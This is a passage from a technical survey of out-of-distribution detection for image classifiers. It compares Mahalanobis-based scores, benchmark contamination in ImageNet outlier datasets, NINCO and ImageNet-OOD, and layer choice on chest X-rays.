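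The two scores did differ when Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted the detector on one outlier dataset and tested it on another. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and the detector fitted on SVHN, the original version's AUROC was 58.4% on Tiny ImageNet and 43.4% on LSUN, while the marginal version reached 85.1% and 76.7%. But on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the original did better, with 98.4% on LSUN against 93.0%. In some cases, the choice of outliers for fitting mattered more than the choice of score. When the detector for the same CIFAR-100 ResNet was fitted on Tiny ImageNet instead, both scores detected SVHN with an AUROC above 90%.

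Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score as an input to the detector because the Mahalanobis score seems to use information that the softmax doesn't. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and fitted on SVHN, this raised the marginal detector's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 74.1% to 86.3%. For the ResNet, the AUROC fell from 85.1% to 70.0%, so adding ODIN's score doesn't reliably improve detection.

None of the 18 pairs sets CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

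### The relative Mahalanobis score

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied that pair and proposed nearly the opposite remedy. They use the distance to the same single Gaussian, but subtract it:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(x) = \min_k \mathrm{MD}_k(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x)$$

$\mathrm{MD}_k$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $k$, and $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the squared distance to the Gaussian fitted to all the training data, which is $-M_0(x)$ in the notation above. Apart from constants, the difference for the nearest class compares how well that class and the whole training set fit an image's features. A high value suggests that the image is out-of-distribution.

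Their simulation shows why subtraction can help. Two ID classes differ only in the first of 1,024 features, where their means are −1 and 1. Every feature has a standard deviation of 0.25 within a class. The outliers lie around −3 and 3 in the first feature and look like ID data in the rest. A single Gaussian fitted to both classes has a variance of 1.0625 in the first feature and matches the class Gaussians in the other 1,023.

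Those other features say nothing about whether an input is an outlier, but they add about 1,023 to its distance. This sum varies from one input to the next, with a standard deviation of about 45. Suppose it happens to be somewhat high for an ID input and somewhat low for an outlier:

| | ID input, first feature 1.25 | Outlier, first feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First feature, distance to nearest class | 1 | 64 |
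| Other features, either distance | 1,070 | 1,000 |
| Total distance to nearest class | 1,071 | 1,064 |
| Total distance to the single Gaussian | 1,071.5 | 1,008.5 |
| Relative score | −0.5 | 55.5 |

The ordinary distance ranks the ID input as more suspicious than the outlier. The 1,023 shared features cancel in the relative score, so it ranks the outlier as more suspicious. Over the whole simulation, Ren and colleagues found an AUROC of 83.1% for the ordinary score and 100% for the relative one.

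They saw a similar pattern in real features. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images lay farther out than ID images along the 120 directions of largest variance. Along the remaining directions, the two groups had about the same average distance, but these directions still contributed much of the total distance. The next table gives the AUROC for several networks, each as Mahalanobis → relative Mahalanobis. CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions.

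| Network | CIFAR-100 as ID | CIFAR-10 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | 74.9% → 81.0% | 88.5% → 89.7% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained only | 67.2% → 79.9% | 84.9% → 89.7% |
| CLIP, pretrained only | 71.4% → 81.8% | 83.6% → 91.2% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned on the ID dataset | 94.4% → 93.1% | 99.9% → 98.8% |

The gains are large with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, except after fine-tuning, where subtraction makes detection slightly worse. The gains over MSP are smaller. On the Wide ResNet, MSP reached 80.1% and 89.3%, and the relative score is less than a point better whichever CIFAR dataset is the ID dataset. On a task with bacterial DNA sequences, the relative score raised the AUROC from 53.1% to 69.0%, compared with 66.5% for MSP.

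### How far similarity explains the disagreement

Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the distance to a single Gaussian detects outliers well, but Ren and colleagues improved detection by removing that distance from the score. One explanation is that house numbers differ from CIFAR images in ways the classifier ignores, such as framing and colour, so they stand out along feature directions it hardly uses. The two CIFAR datasets share those properties, so when one is tested against the other, these directions only add noise.

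Ren and colleagues' tests of the marginal score fit this account. On the Wide ResNet, the score had an AUROC of 83.8% with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and 52.9%, close to chance, with CIFAR-100. When they computed the class-based distance from only the 76 directions of largest variance, the AUROC was 79.7%, higher than with all directions. Leaving out the top directions made detection worse, whereas Kamoi and Kobayashi had found that leaving out the top nine made no difference for SVHN. However, the two studies used different networks, and neither tested both kinds of outliers on the same network.

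Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD results include both near-OOD and far-OOD data, and the relative score beats the plain score on both. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, its advantage is 5.6 points on near-OOD data and 2.5 on far-OOD data. With CIFAR-100, the advantages are 21.5 and 13.5 points respectively. Subtraction therefore helps in both cases, but it helps more when the datasets are similar. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the distance to a single Gaussian can be enough to detect house numbers even if subtracting it works better still.

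The network's features matter at least as much as the datasets. Fine-tuning the vision transformer reversed the effect of subtraction on the same two datasets. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the features that don't help distinguish classes, which leaves less noise to subtract.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) provide a stronger test in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They applied the single-Gaussian score to pretrained vision transformers not trained on CIFAR-10, and fitted the Gaussian to CIFAR-10 images without labels. DINO is a family of networks pretrained on images without labels, and S, B and L are the small, base and large sizes.

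| Network | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pretrained with labels | 94.2% | 86.9% |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 76.1% | 89.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 82.9% | 95.2% |
| DINOv3 ViT-S | 99.7% | 86.4% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 99.0% | 92.3% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 98.3% | 97.0% |

Ren and colleagues found this score useless with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and mediocre with CIFAR-10, but here it reaches 97.0% on the similar pair. With the first two DINO versions, the house numbers in SVHN are even harder to detect than CIFAR-100 images. The detector uses only the network's features, so SVHN can be harder to detect even though a person would call it the more distant dataset. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* likewise concludes that the learned features largely determine how well detection works.

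### Large pretrained transformers

Fort and colleagues raised the best AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from about 85% to 96%. They used a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates each patch to the others. The network was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They also applied the same procedure to several other architectures.

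| Network, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, a ResNet, smaller version | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| BiT, larger version | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision transformer with ResNet layers in front | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |

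The detector is still the plain Mahalanobis score, and most of the improvement comes from the network. With this network, even MSP beats the earlier record. Pretraining data can't fully explain the improvement, because the larger BiT network had the same pretraining data as the transformer and slightly higher accuracy, but its AUROC was five points lower.

Labels in pretraining helped too. A vision transformer pretrained without labels reached 88.8%, while one pretrained with labels reached 93.1%. Fine-tuning of the second model was stopped early so that both had about the same classification accuracy.

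Fort and colleagues then gave the detector examples of the outliers. One CIFAR-10 training image per class, ten images in all, raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten per class raised it to 99.5%. With CLIP, they supplied class names instead of example images. The AUROC was 69.5% with the CIFAR-100 names alone and 94.7% when they added the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These results are useful to someone who knows which outliers to expect, but, as in the 2018 experiment, they don't measure how well the detectors would find other outliers.

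### Results from 2026

Two papers from 2026 test the CIFAR pair on networks pretrained in other ways. Barkley and colleagues train a small diffusion model on DINOv3 features, and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* uses CLIP to compare an image with texts chosen to describe things outside the ID classes.

| Work | Pretraining | AUROC, CIFAR-100 as ID | AUROC, CIFAR-10 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
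| Fort and colleagues | ImageNet-21k, with labels | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| Barkley and colleagues | About 1.7 billion images, without labels | 94.3% | 96.9% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | Image–caption pairs from the web | 84.2% | 91.8% |

Neither passes the 2021 figures, although Barkley and colleagues come within two points in both directions without using class labels or fine-tuning the network.

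### Classes already seen in pretraining

Every network in that table was probably pretrained on images of cats and trucks, and ImageNet-21k has labels for both. When a CIFAR-100 classifier built on such a network rejects a CIFAR-10 cat, it rejects a class that is missing from its own labels but was probably present in the pretraining data. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls this information leakage and warns that a model may identify outliers it has already learned instead of inferring that they are unfamiliar.

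Some evidence suggests that pretraining on data similar to the outliers helps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared 54 ImageNet classifiers and credits strong results to diverse pretraining data that include such examples. *In or Out?* split the outlier classes of NINCO by whether they also appear in ImageNet-21k, and most models did better on those that do. The two groups contain 9 and 55 classes and differ in difficulty, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

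Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* that exposure to outliers during pretraining can also hurt detection. They took small vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1K, trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-100, and used other ImageNet images as outliers. MSP's AUROC was 89.5% with labelled pretraining but 56.6% with DINO pretraining, which uses no labels. With CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, the two networks scored nearly the same, at 75.7% and 73.3%.

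Their explanation is that labelled pretraining gathers each class into a tight cluster, so images from an unfamiliar class tend to fall outside the regions the new layer assigns to known classes. Pretraining without labels leaves each class more scattered, and some images from an unfamiliar class fall inside those regions. Fort and colleagues' network had labelled pretraining, and it did better on the CIFAR pair than the two networks from 2026.

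Miyai and colleagues themselves count the CIFAR pair as unseen, because its small, blurry images look unlike ImageNet photographs. This answers only part of the objection, since a network that may never have been trained on such blurry images has still learned what a cat looks like.

A better reply is that deployed classifiers are pretrained too. Miyai and colleagues point out that developers now commonly start from a large pretrained network, and users may well submit images like the web images it was trained on. For a product that sorts everyday photographs, testing a pretrained network on outliers that resemble its pretraining data is therefore more realistic than testing a network trained from scratch. The reply is weaker for a clinic facing a new disease, which no pretraining data could have included.

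Two experiments come closer to that case. *OpenPatch* (2023), which detects unfamiliar 3D objects, repeated its pretraining after removing every class related to those in the test. Performance fell only slightly, and the smaller pretraining set could explain most of the drop. Fort and colleagues used DNA sequences, with bacteria discovered before 2011 as the known classes and bacteria discovered after 2016 as the test outliers. They pretrained a transformer on unlabelled sequences that included none of the test outliers' classes. Its AUROC with the Mahalanobis score was 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network without pretraining. Part of that gain may come from the switch to a transformer, and 77.5% is still far below the 96% their paper reports for photographs.

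## What the ImageNet test images contain

Many ordinary photographs don't qualify as outliers because the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K include plate, pole, hay and seashore. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each outlier dataset by eye for objects from these classes. They left unclear cases out of the count.

| Outlier dataset | Where the images come from | Share showing a known object |
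|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 categories of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi from iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| Textures | Surface patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, a share near 50% is accurate to within about five percentage points, so the order of the top few datasets is uncertain, but the gap between them and OpenImage-O is too large to be explained by sampling error. Human labellers had already checked OpenImage-O image by image, whereas the creators of most of the other datasets had selected whole categories.

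### Two kinds of contamination

Some of the overlap with ImageNet-1K is clear from the category labels alone. The Places subset contains 50 scene categories that were thought to be absent from ImageNet-1K, but hayfield overlaps with the ImageNet class hay, and cornfield with corn. The underwater category mostly shows coral reefs and scuba divers, which are both ImageNet classes. The largest group in Species is fungi, and ImageNet-1K has a class for mushrooms.

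Other known objects appear by accident. A picture of the sky may include a plane, a table knife usually lies beside a plate, and a close-up labelled "striped" may well show a zebra. Choosing better categories can't remove these objects. Dropping the four Textures categories that coincide with ImageNet classes (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled) only lowers the share of images in that dataset with known objects from 25.6% to 20.0%.

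Even overlapping labels are hard to find automatically. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges word meanings in a tree. A filter that drops every category above or below a known class in the tree still misses some overlaps. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, but its pictures mostly show German shepherds, a known class. To find such cases from the pictures alone, a program would already need to do much of what the benchmark is meant to test.

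### What contamination does to the scores

The effect on FPR95 is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the share of supposed outliers that show known objects, $a$ the share of those that the detector accepts, and $m$ the share of true outliers that it accepts by mistake. The benchmark then reports

$$\text{FPR95} = p\,a + (1-p)\,m$$

In Species, $p$ is 57%. A detector that accepts that 57% as readily as ImageNet's own test images has $a = 95\%$. Its reported FPR95 is at least 0.57 × 0.95, or 54%, even if it rejects every true outlier. The corresponding minimum is 40% for SSB-hard and 5% for OpenImage-O.

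Real detectors can score below this floor of 54%. On a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 49.5% on the Species sample. By the formula, it accepted only about 75% of the images with known objects. It may have rejected the others because a mushroom in a naturalist's photograph can look different from ImageNet's mushrooms, or because the known object was small or half hidden. A detector can go below 54% only by rejecting more images with known objects than it should, and doing so improves its score on the benchmark.

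AUROC is limited here much as overlapping Tiny ImageNet pictures would limit it for CIFAR-10. A detector should reach at most $1 - p/2$, which is 79% for SSB-hard.

SSB-hard is still in regular use because new detectors such as FOLD follow OpenOOD v1.5, which groups it with NINCO as the near-OOD test for ImageNet. NINCO images contain no objects from ImageNet-1K classes, but some SSB-hard images do, so a perfect detector would average about 90% on the group rather than 100%. The best near-OOD result that Zhang and colleagues report for ImageNet-1K is 82.2%, about 8 points below that maximum.

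### Results before and after cleaning

The next table gives the FPR95 of two detectors, both using the same pretrained transformer, first on each full sample and then on the images left after cleaning.

| Outlier dataset | MSP, full → cleaned | Mahalanobis, full → cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% → 39.9% | 58.3% → 32.0% |
| Species | 66.2% → 40.7% | 49.5% → 16.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 35.2% → 36.1% | 10.2% → 10.1% |
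| iNaturalist plants | 15.2% → 14.1% | 2.0% → 0.5% |

The two detectors look almost equal on the full Places sample, but Mahalanobis leads by eight points after cleaning. Both detectors accept roughly three quarters of the images removed in cleaning. Those images make up more than half the sample, so they hide most of the difference between the detectors on the true outliers.

On Species, more than 85% of the Mahalanobis score's apparent errors were images of known objects. Cleaning a dataset lowers FPR95 by $p(a-m)$, so the drop is largest for the detectors that best separate images with known objects from true outliers, which is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

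The last row shows that a little contamination matters more as detectors improve. Only 2.5% of the plant images show a known object, which barely changes the result for MSP. But the Mahalanobis score accepts just 2.0% of the full sample, about eight of 400 images, and only about two of those are true outliers.

### Why better classifiers can look worse

Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose 40% of the images in a test set show known objects. A strong classifier correctly accepts 90% of those images and wrongly accepts 30% of the true outliers. A weak classifier accepts 50% of the known objects and 45% of the outliers. The strong classifier is better on both counts, but its reported FPR95 is worse, at 54% against 47%.

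*In or Out?* gives real examples, using MSP with a vision transformer and a weaker ResNet-50. One picture shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. The transformer recognises the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and its confidence is high enough that the detector accepts the image, which the benchmark counts as an error. ResNet-50 recognises nothing in the picture, so its confidence is low and the detector correctly rejects the image by the benchmark's labels.

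A more debatable example shows a flying fox, a kind of bat that ImageNet-1K doesn't include, with oranges in the background. The transformer accepts the image because of the oranges. ResNet-50 classifies the bat as a squirrel monkey, but with too little confidence to pass the threshold. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein count any image with a known object as in-distribution, wherever the object appears, so the transformer is right by their rule. But someone who wants to know what the picture mainly shows would get "orange" for a photograph of a bat, and might prefer that the model reject the image.

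Incidental contamination depends partly on what the classifier is for. A stricter rule about the main object would count some of the background cases as valid outliers, which would lower the shares in the first table. A hayfield would still count as a picture of hay.

### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein assembled NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a replacement. Its images fall into 64 classes, 35 of which come from Species. The rest come from collections of food, scenes, household objects and nursing-home equipment, from ImageNet-21K, and from the web.

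The researchers first decided whether each candidate class was new. An ImageNet class often has several names, and they excluded anything that fits even one of them. The class orangutan, for example, includes the scientific name of the Bornean species, but Sumatran orangutans still fit the name "orangutan", so they can't be outliers. Northern elephant seals count as outliers because they lack the external ears that distinguish sea lions, the nearest known class.

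They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring labellers. The screen showed a vision transformer's five most likely classes for each picture, to help them remember the thousand classes. They removed an image if any known object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the new class itself was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. The suggestions could have slightly biased the selection, since they draw attention to objects that a transformer recognises.

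Because the images are sorted into classes, the benchmark can show where a detector fails. The Mahalanobis score on a pretrained transformer has an average FPR95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes, compared with 51.9% for MSP. But the average covers a huge range:

| NINCO class | FPR95, Mahalanobis | Known class it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
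| Donuts | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Sweet pea | 0% | None reported |

People also find fur seals hard to recognise, but the task isn't impossible. A transformer trained to recognise all the ImageNet-21K classes, which include fur seals, labels 92% of these pictures correctly and only 6% as sea lions. Most people would immediately notice the failures on donuts and quesadillas.

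The choice of classes still affects the average. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein chose classes they thought would be varied and difficult, because there is no list of every kind of image a classifier might be given that they could sample at random. They recommend reporting results for each class, so that readers can check the classes relevant to their own use. They also released the 2,715 true outliers left over from cleaning eleven older datasets.

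NINCO also changes some rankings. On the older datasets, ViM was the best detector for the pretrained transformer, and the relative Mahalanobis score came sixth. On NINCO, the plain Mahalanobis score is first and the relative one second. This change may come from NINCO's different classes, its cleaner images, or both, so the comparison of the same datasets before and after cleaning is better evidence of what contamination does.

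### Simple synthetic tests

A broken camera or a covered lens may send the classifier a completely black image, which a detector should flag. Natural photographs don't cover such failures, so *In or Out?* adds 17 "unit tests", a software engineering term for small checks of one function each. Each test consists of 400 generated images of one type, such as plain black, plain white, random colours, stripes, noise, or an ImageNet photograph with its pixels shuffled.

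A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of its images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein suggest reporting the number of failed tests separately instead of averaging these results with those on photographs. An FPR95 of 20% on plain colours would be alarming but would hardly affect an average over many classes.

Good results on photographs did not guarantee good results on other images. The table gives the share of images accepted when the classifier was a vision transformer and when it was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

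| Network and detector | Black | White | Shades of grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Mahalanobis score, its relative variant and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. A score based on the angle between an image's features and the class means failed several tests on only seven. On BiT, a pretrained ResNet, MSP failed 11 of the 17 tests, while the Mahalanobis score passed them all. The outcome depends on the combination of network and detector, so anyone deploying a detector has to run the tests on their own network.

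### A known class labelled as unknown

Only some of the supposed outliers in the contaminated ImageNet sets are familiar. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a benchmark of documents sorted by type, where the supposed outliers were memos and all of them were familiar. The detector tested on it switches off some of a transformer's internal components and measures how the model's representation of a document changes. Its AUROC on the memos was 32.6%, far worse than chance.

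The classifier had been trained on memos, and the detector had been fitted on documents that included them, so it correctly treated memos as familiar. A detector that rates a known class exactly as familiar as the others would score 50%. The score here was even lower, which means that memos looked more typical of the training data than the other known documents did.

Balachandran then trained new classifiers without memos and repeated the test. The linear classifier in the last row of the table is a diagnostic rather than a detector, because it uses labelled examples of both groups.

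| Method | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector under test | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis score | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| KNN | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Linear classifier with labels | 100% | 98.5% |

Every detector improved greatly, so the low scores came from the test rather than from a weakness in one method. A second, simpler check kept the original classifier and replaced the memos with advertisements, a class the classifier had never seen. The first detector then reached an AUROC of 93.6%.

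The results in the first column suggest a way to spot leaks. A classifier learns to separate its own classes, so a linear classifier trained with labels easily picks out images of a known class, but detectors fitted only on ID data don't find them unusual. Balachandran's rule is therefore to suspect a leak when the linear classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and those of the Mahalanobis score and KNN are both below 65%. In trials on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean tests. These 52 trials used only four trained networks, so they are weaker evidence about other networks than 52 trials on separate networks would be.

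The false alarm came from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The datasets are so similar that the detectors reached only 63.5%, even though no class had leaked. A more reliable check is to refit the detector without the suspect class, keeping the network unchanged. In the trials, this raised the better detector's AUROC from 25–78% to 81–100%.

An audit of 24 standard pairs of image datasets flagged only that same pair. The usual cross-dataset test seems safe from this mistake because its outliers come from a separate collection. The mistake is more likely when researchers split one dataset by class, since they may forget to remove the held-out class from the training data.

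### Images that look different

A test set with no known objects can still mislead if its images differ from the ID images in ways unrelated to their classes. Resizing can introduce such differences. A program can shrink a picture to a quarter of its width by averaging each four-by-four block of pixels, or by keeping one pixel from each block. Averaging dims a bright line one pixel wide to a quarter of its brightness. Keeping one pixel per block either leaves the line at full brightness or removes it, and breaks slanted lines into fragments.

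If the outliers were resized with one method and the ID images with the other, a detector could separate them by the roughness of their edges, a shortcut that networks trained on outliers can also learn. OpenOOD v1.5 excludes ODIN's shrunken Tiny ImageNet images because they have visible artifacts. The way these images were prepared may partly explain Lee and colleagues' high detection rates on them.

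Differences between image sources can have subtler effects. For instance, photographers on iNaturalist frame their subjects differently from the people who took the web pictures in ImageNet. Most images in NINCO and OpenImage-O, which contain few or no known objects, still come from outside ImageNet.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove this difference by taking outliers from ImageNet-21K, whose images came from the same collection process as those of ImageNet-1K. That is also the source of several badly contaminated sets, so they filtered it heavily:

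1. Remove the ImageNet-1K classes and every class above or below them in the WordNet tree.
2. Remove all living things, because WordNet arranges them inconsistently. "Herbivore", for example, isn't above the known class for cattle.
3. Remove classes that fit a broader version of a known class. A classifier of dogs and vehicles may really have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and for that classifier a cat is arguably just an unusual animal.
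4. Inspect the remaining classes by eye and drop those that people can't reliably tell from a known one, such as violas, which look like violins unless the two are side by side.

The manual selection took 20 hours, and a final check for mislabelled images took six more. The result has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

### Newer detectors on matched images

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the detectors. Max-Logit uses the largest logit as its score.

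| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats MSP by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH falls slightly behind MSP, ViM's lead disappears, and none of the nine detectors beats MSP by as much as one point. Much of the newer methods' advantage seems to come from differences in how the images look.

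The two test sets also differ in their classes, which could explain the result. ImageNet-OOD contains no animals or plants, and its classes may be harder to detect. The result applies only to convolutional networks. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis score nearly halved MSP's FPR95 with a pretrained transformer, but with an ordinary ResNet-50 it did worse than MSP, as it does here. NINCO isn't matched in appearance, however, so the transformer's advantage might not hold on ImageNet-OOD.

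A second experiment controls for similarity more directly. It compares ImageNet-OOD, whose classes are new, with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of known classes. Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network trained on another photo collection. They sorted each dataset by this distance, divided it into 100 groups and computed each group's AUROC against ImageNet-1K.

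Measuring distance from ImageNet gives a gradual scale in place of a single division into near and far. Detection generally became easier as the distance grew. But at the same distance, ViM, ReAct (which caps unusually large features) and Energy (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits) were better at flagging renditions of known classes than photographs of new ones. The scale depends on the network used to measure distance, which may underestimate changes in style and so make the renditions seem closer to ImageNet than they are.

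In an example that doesn't depend on any distance measure, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier's confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, ViM and ReAct both ranked the picture as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Afterwards, each ranked it as more familiar than about 61% of them, compared with 95% for MSP.

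The detectors were also run on ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so their outputs should not separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The detectors still tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones, although their performance on new classes was close to chance. A detector can therefore respond to blur even when the network has not learned any classes. The test doesn't measure how much detectors rely on such cues when the network is trained, and some of the methods, including KNN, still compare images with the training data when the weights are random.

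### When a change in appearance should raise an alarm

Sensitivity to appearance is a fault only if the detector is meant to find new classes. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a detector should give a warning when a hospital changes its scanner. A car maker might also want to know when fog makes camera images unlike the training data, even if every object in them belongs to a known class.

Yang and colleagues describe a version of the task, called failure detection, that doesn't require choosing between the two kinds of change. The detector should accept an image if the classifier labels it correctly and flag it otherwise. Images of new classes always count as failures, since every available label is wrong. For example, the detector should accept a sketch of a dog if the classifier labels it "dog" and flag it if the label is "mop".

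The results depend considerably on the task. The table shows AUROC on mixtures of altered images of known classes and ImageNet-OOD images. In the first two columns, the detector should accept all the altered images. In the last two, it should accept only those the classifier labels correctly.

| Detector | New classes: renditions | New classes: sketches | Failures: renditions | Failures: sketches |
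|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.0% | 46.4% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Max-Logit | 40.4% | 41.0% | 68.9% | 72.6% |
| ViM | 35.9% | 31.8% | 67.1% | 64.7% |
| KNN | 36.9% | 26.3% | 52.7% | 47.2% |

All four detectors do worse than chance at detecting new classes. ViM gives a photograph of an unknown object a higher anomaly score than a sketch of a known one only 32% of the time. Most of the detectors do far better at detecting classifier failures, because the classifier mislabels many of the altered images and flagging those images counts as correct. MSP scores best in all four columns.

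With ordinary ImageNet photographs as the ID data, Max-Logit beats MSP by 0.7 points at finding new classes but loses to it by 2.8 points at finding failures. Yang and colleagues traced this to the ImageNet photographs that the classifier mislabels. Max-Logit ranks these as more familiar than MSP does, while the two rank the new classes almost identically. Accepting a mislabelled photograph of a known class counts as a success when the task is to find new classes, but as an error when the task is to find failures. Max-Logit's small lead in the standard test of finding new classes therefore comes from accepting more of the classifier's mistakes, not from recognising new classes better.

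## Which features to read: layers, norms and training recipes

A post-hoc detector can use only the information that remains at the layer it reads. Lee and colleagues used logistic regression to weight the layers of their network, which required examples of outliers. Most later work on the Mahalanobis score uses only the penultimate features. This removes the fitting step, but it assumes that these features are useful for detecting outliers and that they roughly fit the score's distributional model. Studies from 2023 to 2026 have varied the layer, the length of the feature vectors and the training recipe separately. Each can change the results by tens of points.

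### Squares and rings on chest X-rays

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) compared layers using CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. They trained an 18-layer ResNet to tell scans with an enlarged heart from scans with a collapsed lung. They made outliers by pasting a grey square onto held-out scans, at a random position in each. The ID and OOD images were therefore the same scans apart from the square, so a detector could not identify the outliers by differences in hospital, scanner or patient.

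They computed a Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network, with a separate covariance for each class instead of a shared one. The squares were easiest to detect in the earlier layers, and AUROC was poor at the last hidden layer, which supplies the penultimate features. A plausible reason is that early layers respond to edges and local patterns, while later ones mostly keep information that distinguishes the two diagnoses, and a grey square doesn't help with that.

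When a white ring replaced the square, AUROC peaked at a different depth. Anthony and Kamnitsas also fitted layer weights to each shape, as in the 2018 detector, and found that the best weights for one shape made the other harder to detect.

They then tried two more realistic tests. They labelled half of the frontal scans in CheXpert by hand for pacemakers and other medical devices. In one test, classifiers learned to recognise fluid around the lungs from scans without devices, and the outliers were scans with pacemakers. In the other, classifiers learned the same task from men's scans only, and the outliers were women's scans. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet-18 and for VGG-16, an older convolutional design.

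| Score | Pacemakers, ResNet-18 | Women's scans, ResNet-18 | Pacemakers, VGG-16 | Women's scans, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.4% | 57.0% | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| Mahalanobis, equal-weight sum of layers | 64.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| The same sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 70.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% | 76.4% | 76.3% |

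At the last hidden layer, the Mahalanobis score is no better than MSP and only a little better than chance. Another layer of the same ResNet separates images with and without pacemakers with an AUROC of 75%, so a test of the last hidden layer alone would wrongly suggest that pacemakers barely affect the network's features. Leaving that layer out of the sum over layers raises the ResNet's AUROC by six or seven points.

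In both tests the outlier scans look different but still belong to a known class, since a woman or a patient with a pacemaker either has fluid around the lungs or doesn't. These results are therefore weak evidence about which layer is best for detecting a new disease.

### Why the layer is hard to choose in advance

Anthony and Kamnitsas present the last row of the table as an upper bound, since they found the best layer by trying all of them on the test outliers. A hospital couldn't count on getting this result. On the ResNet, the best layer came after the 51st operation for pacemakers and after the 44th for women's scans. These positions can't be found from ID images alone, which show how tightly the known classes cluster at each layer but not at which layer an unfamiliar pattern will fall outside the clusters.

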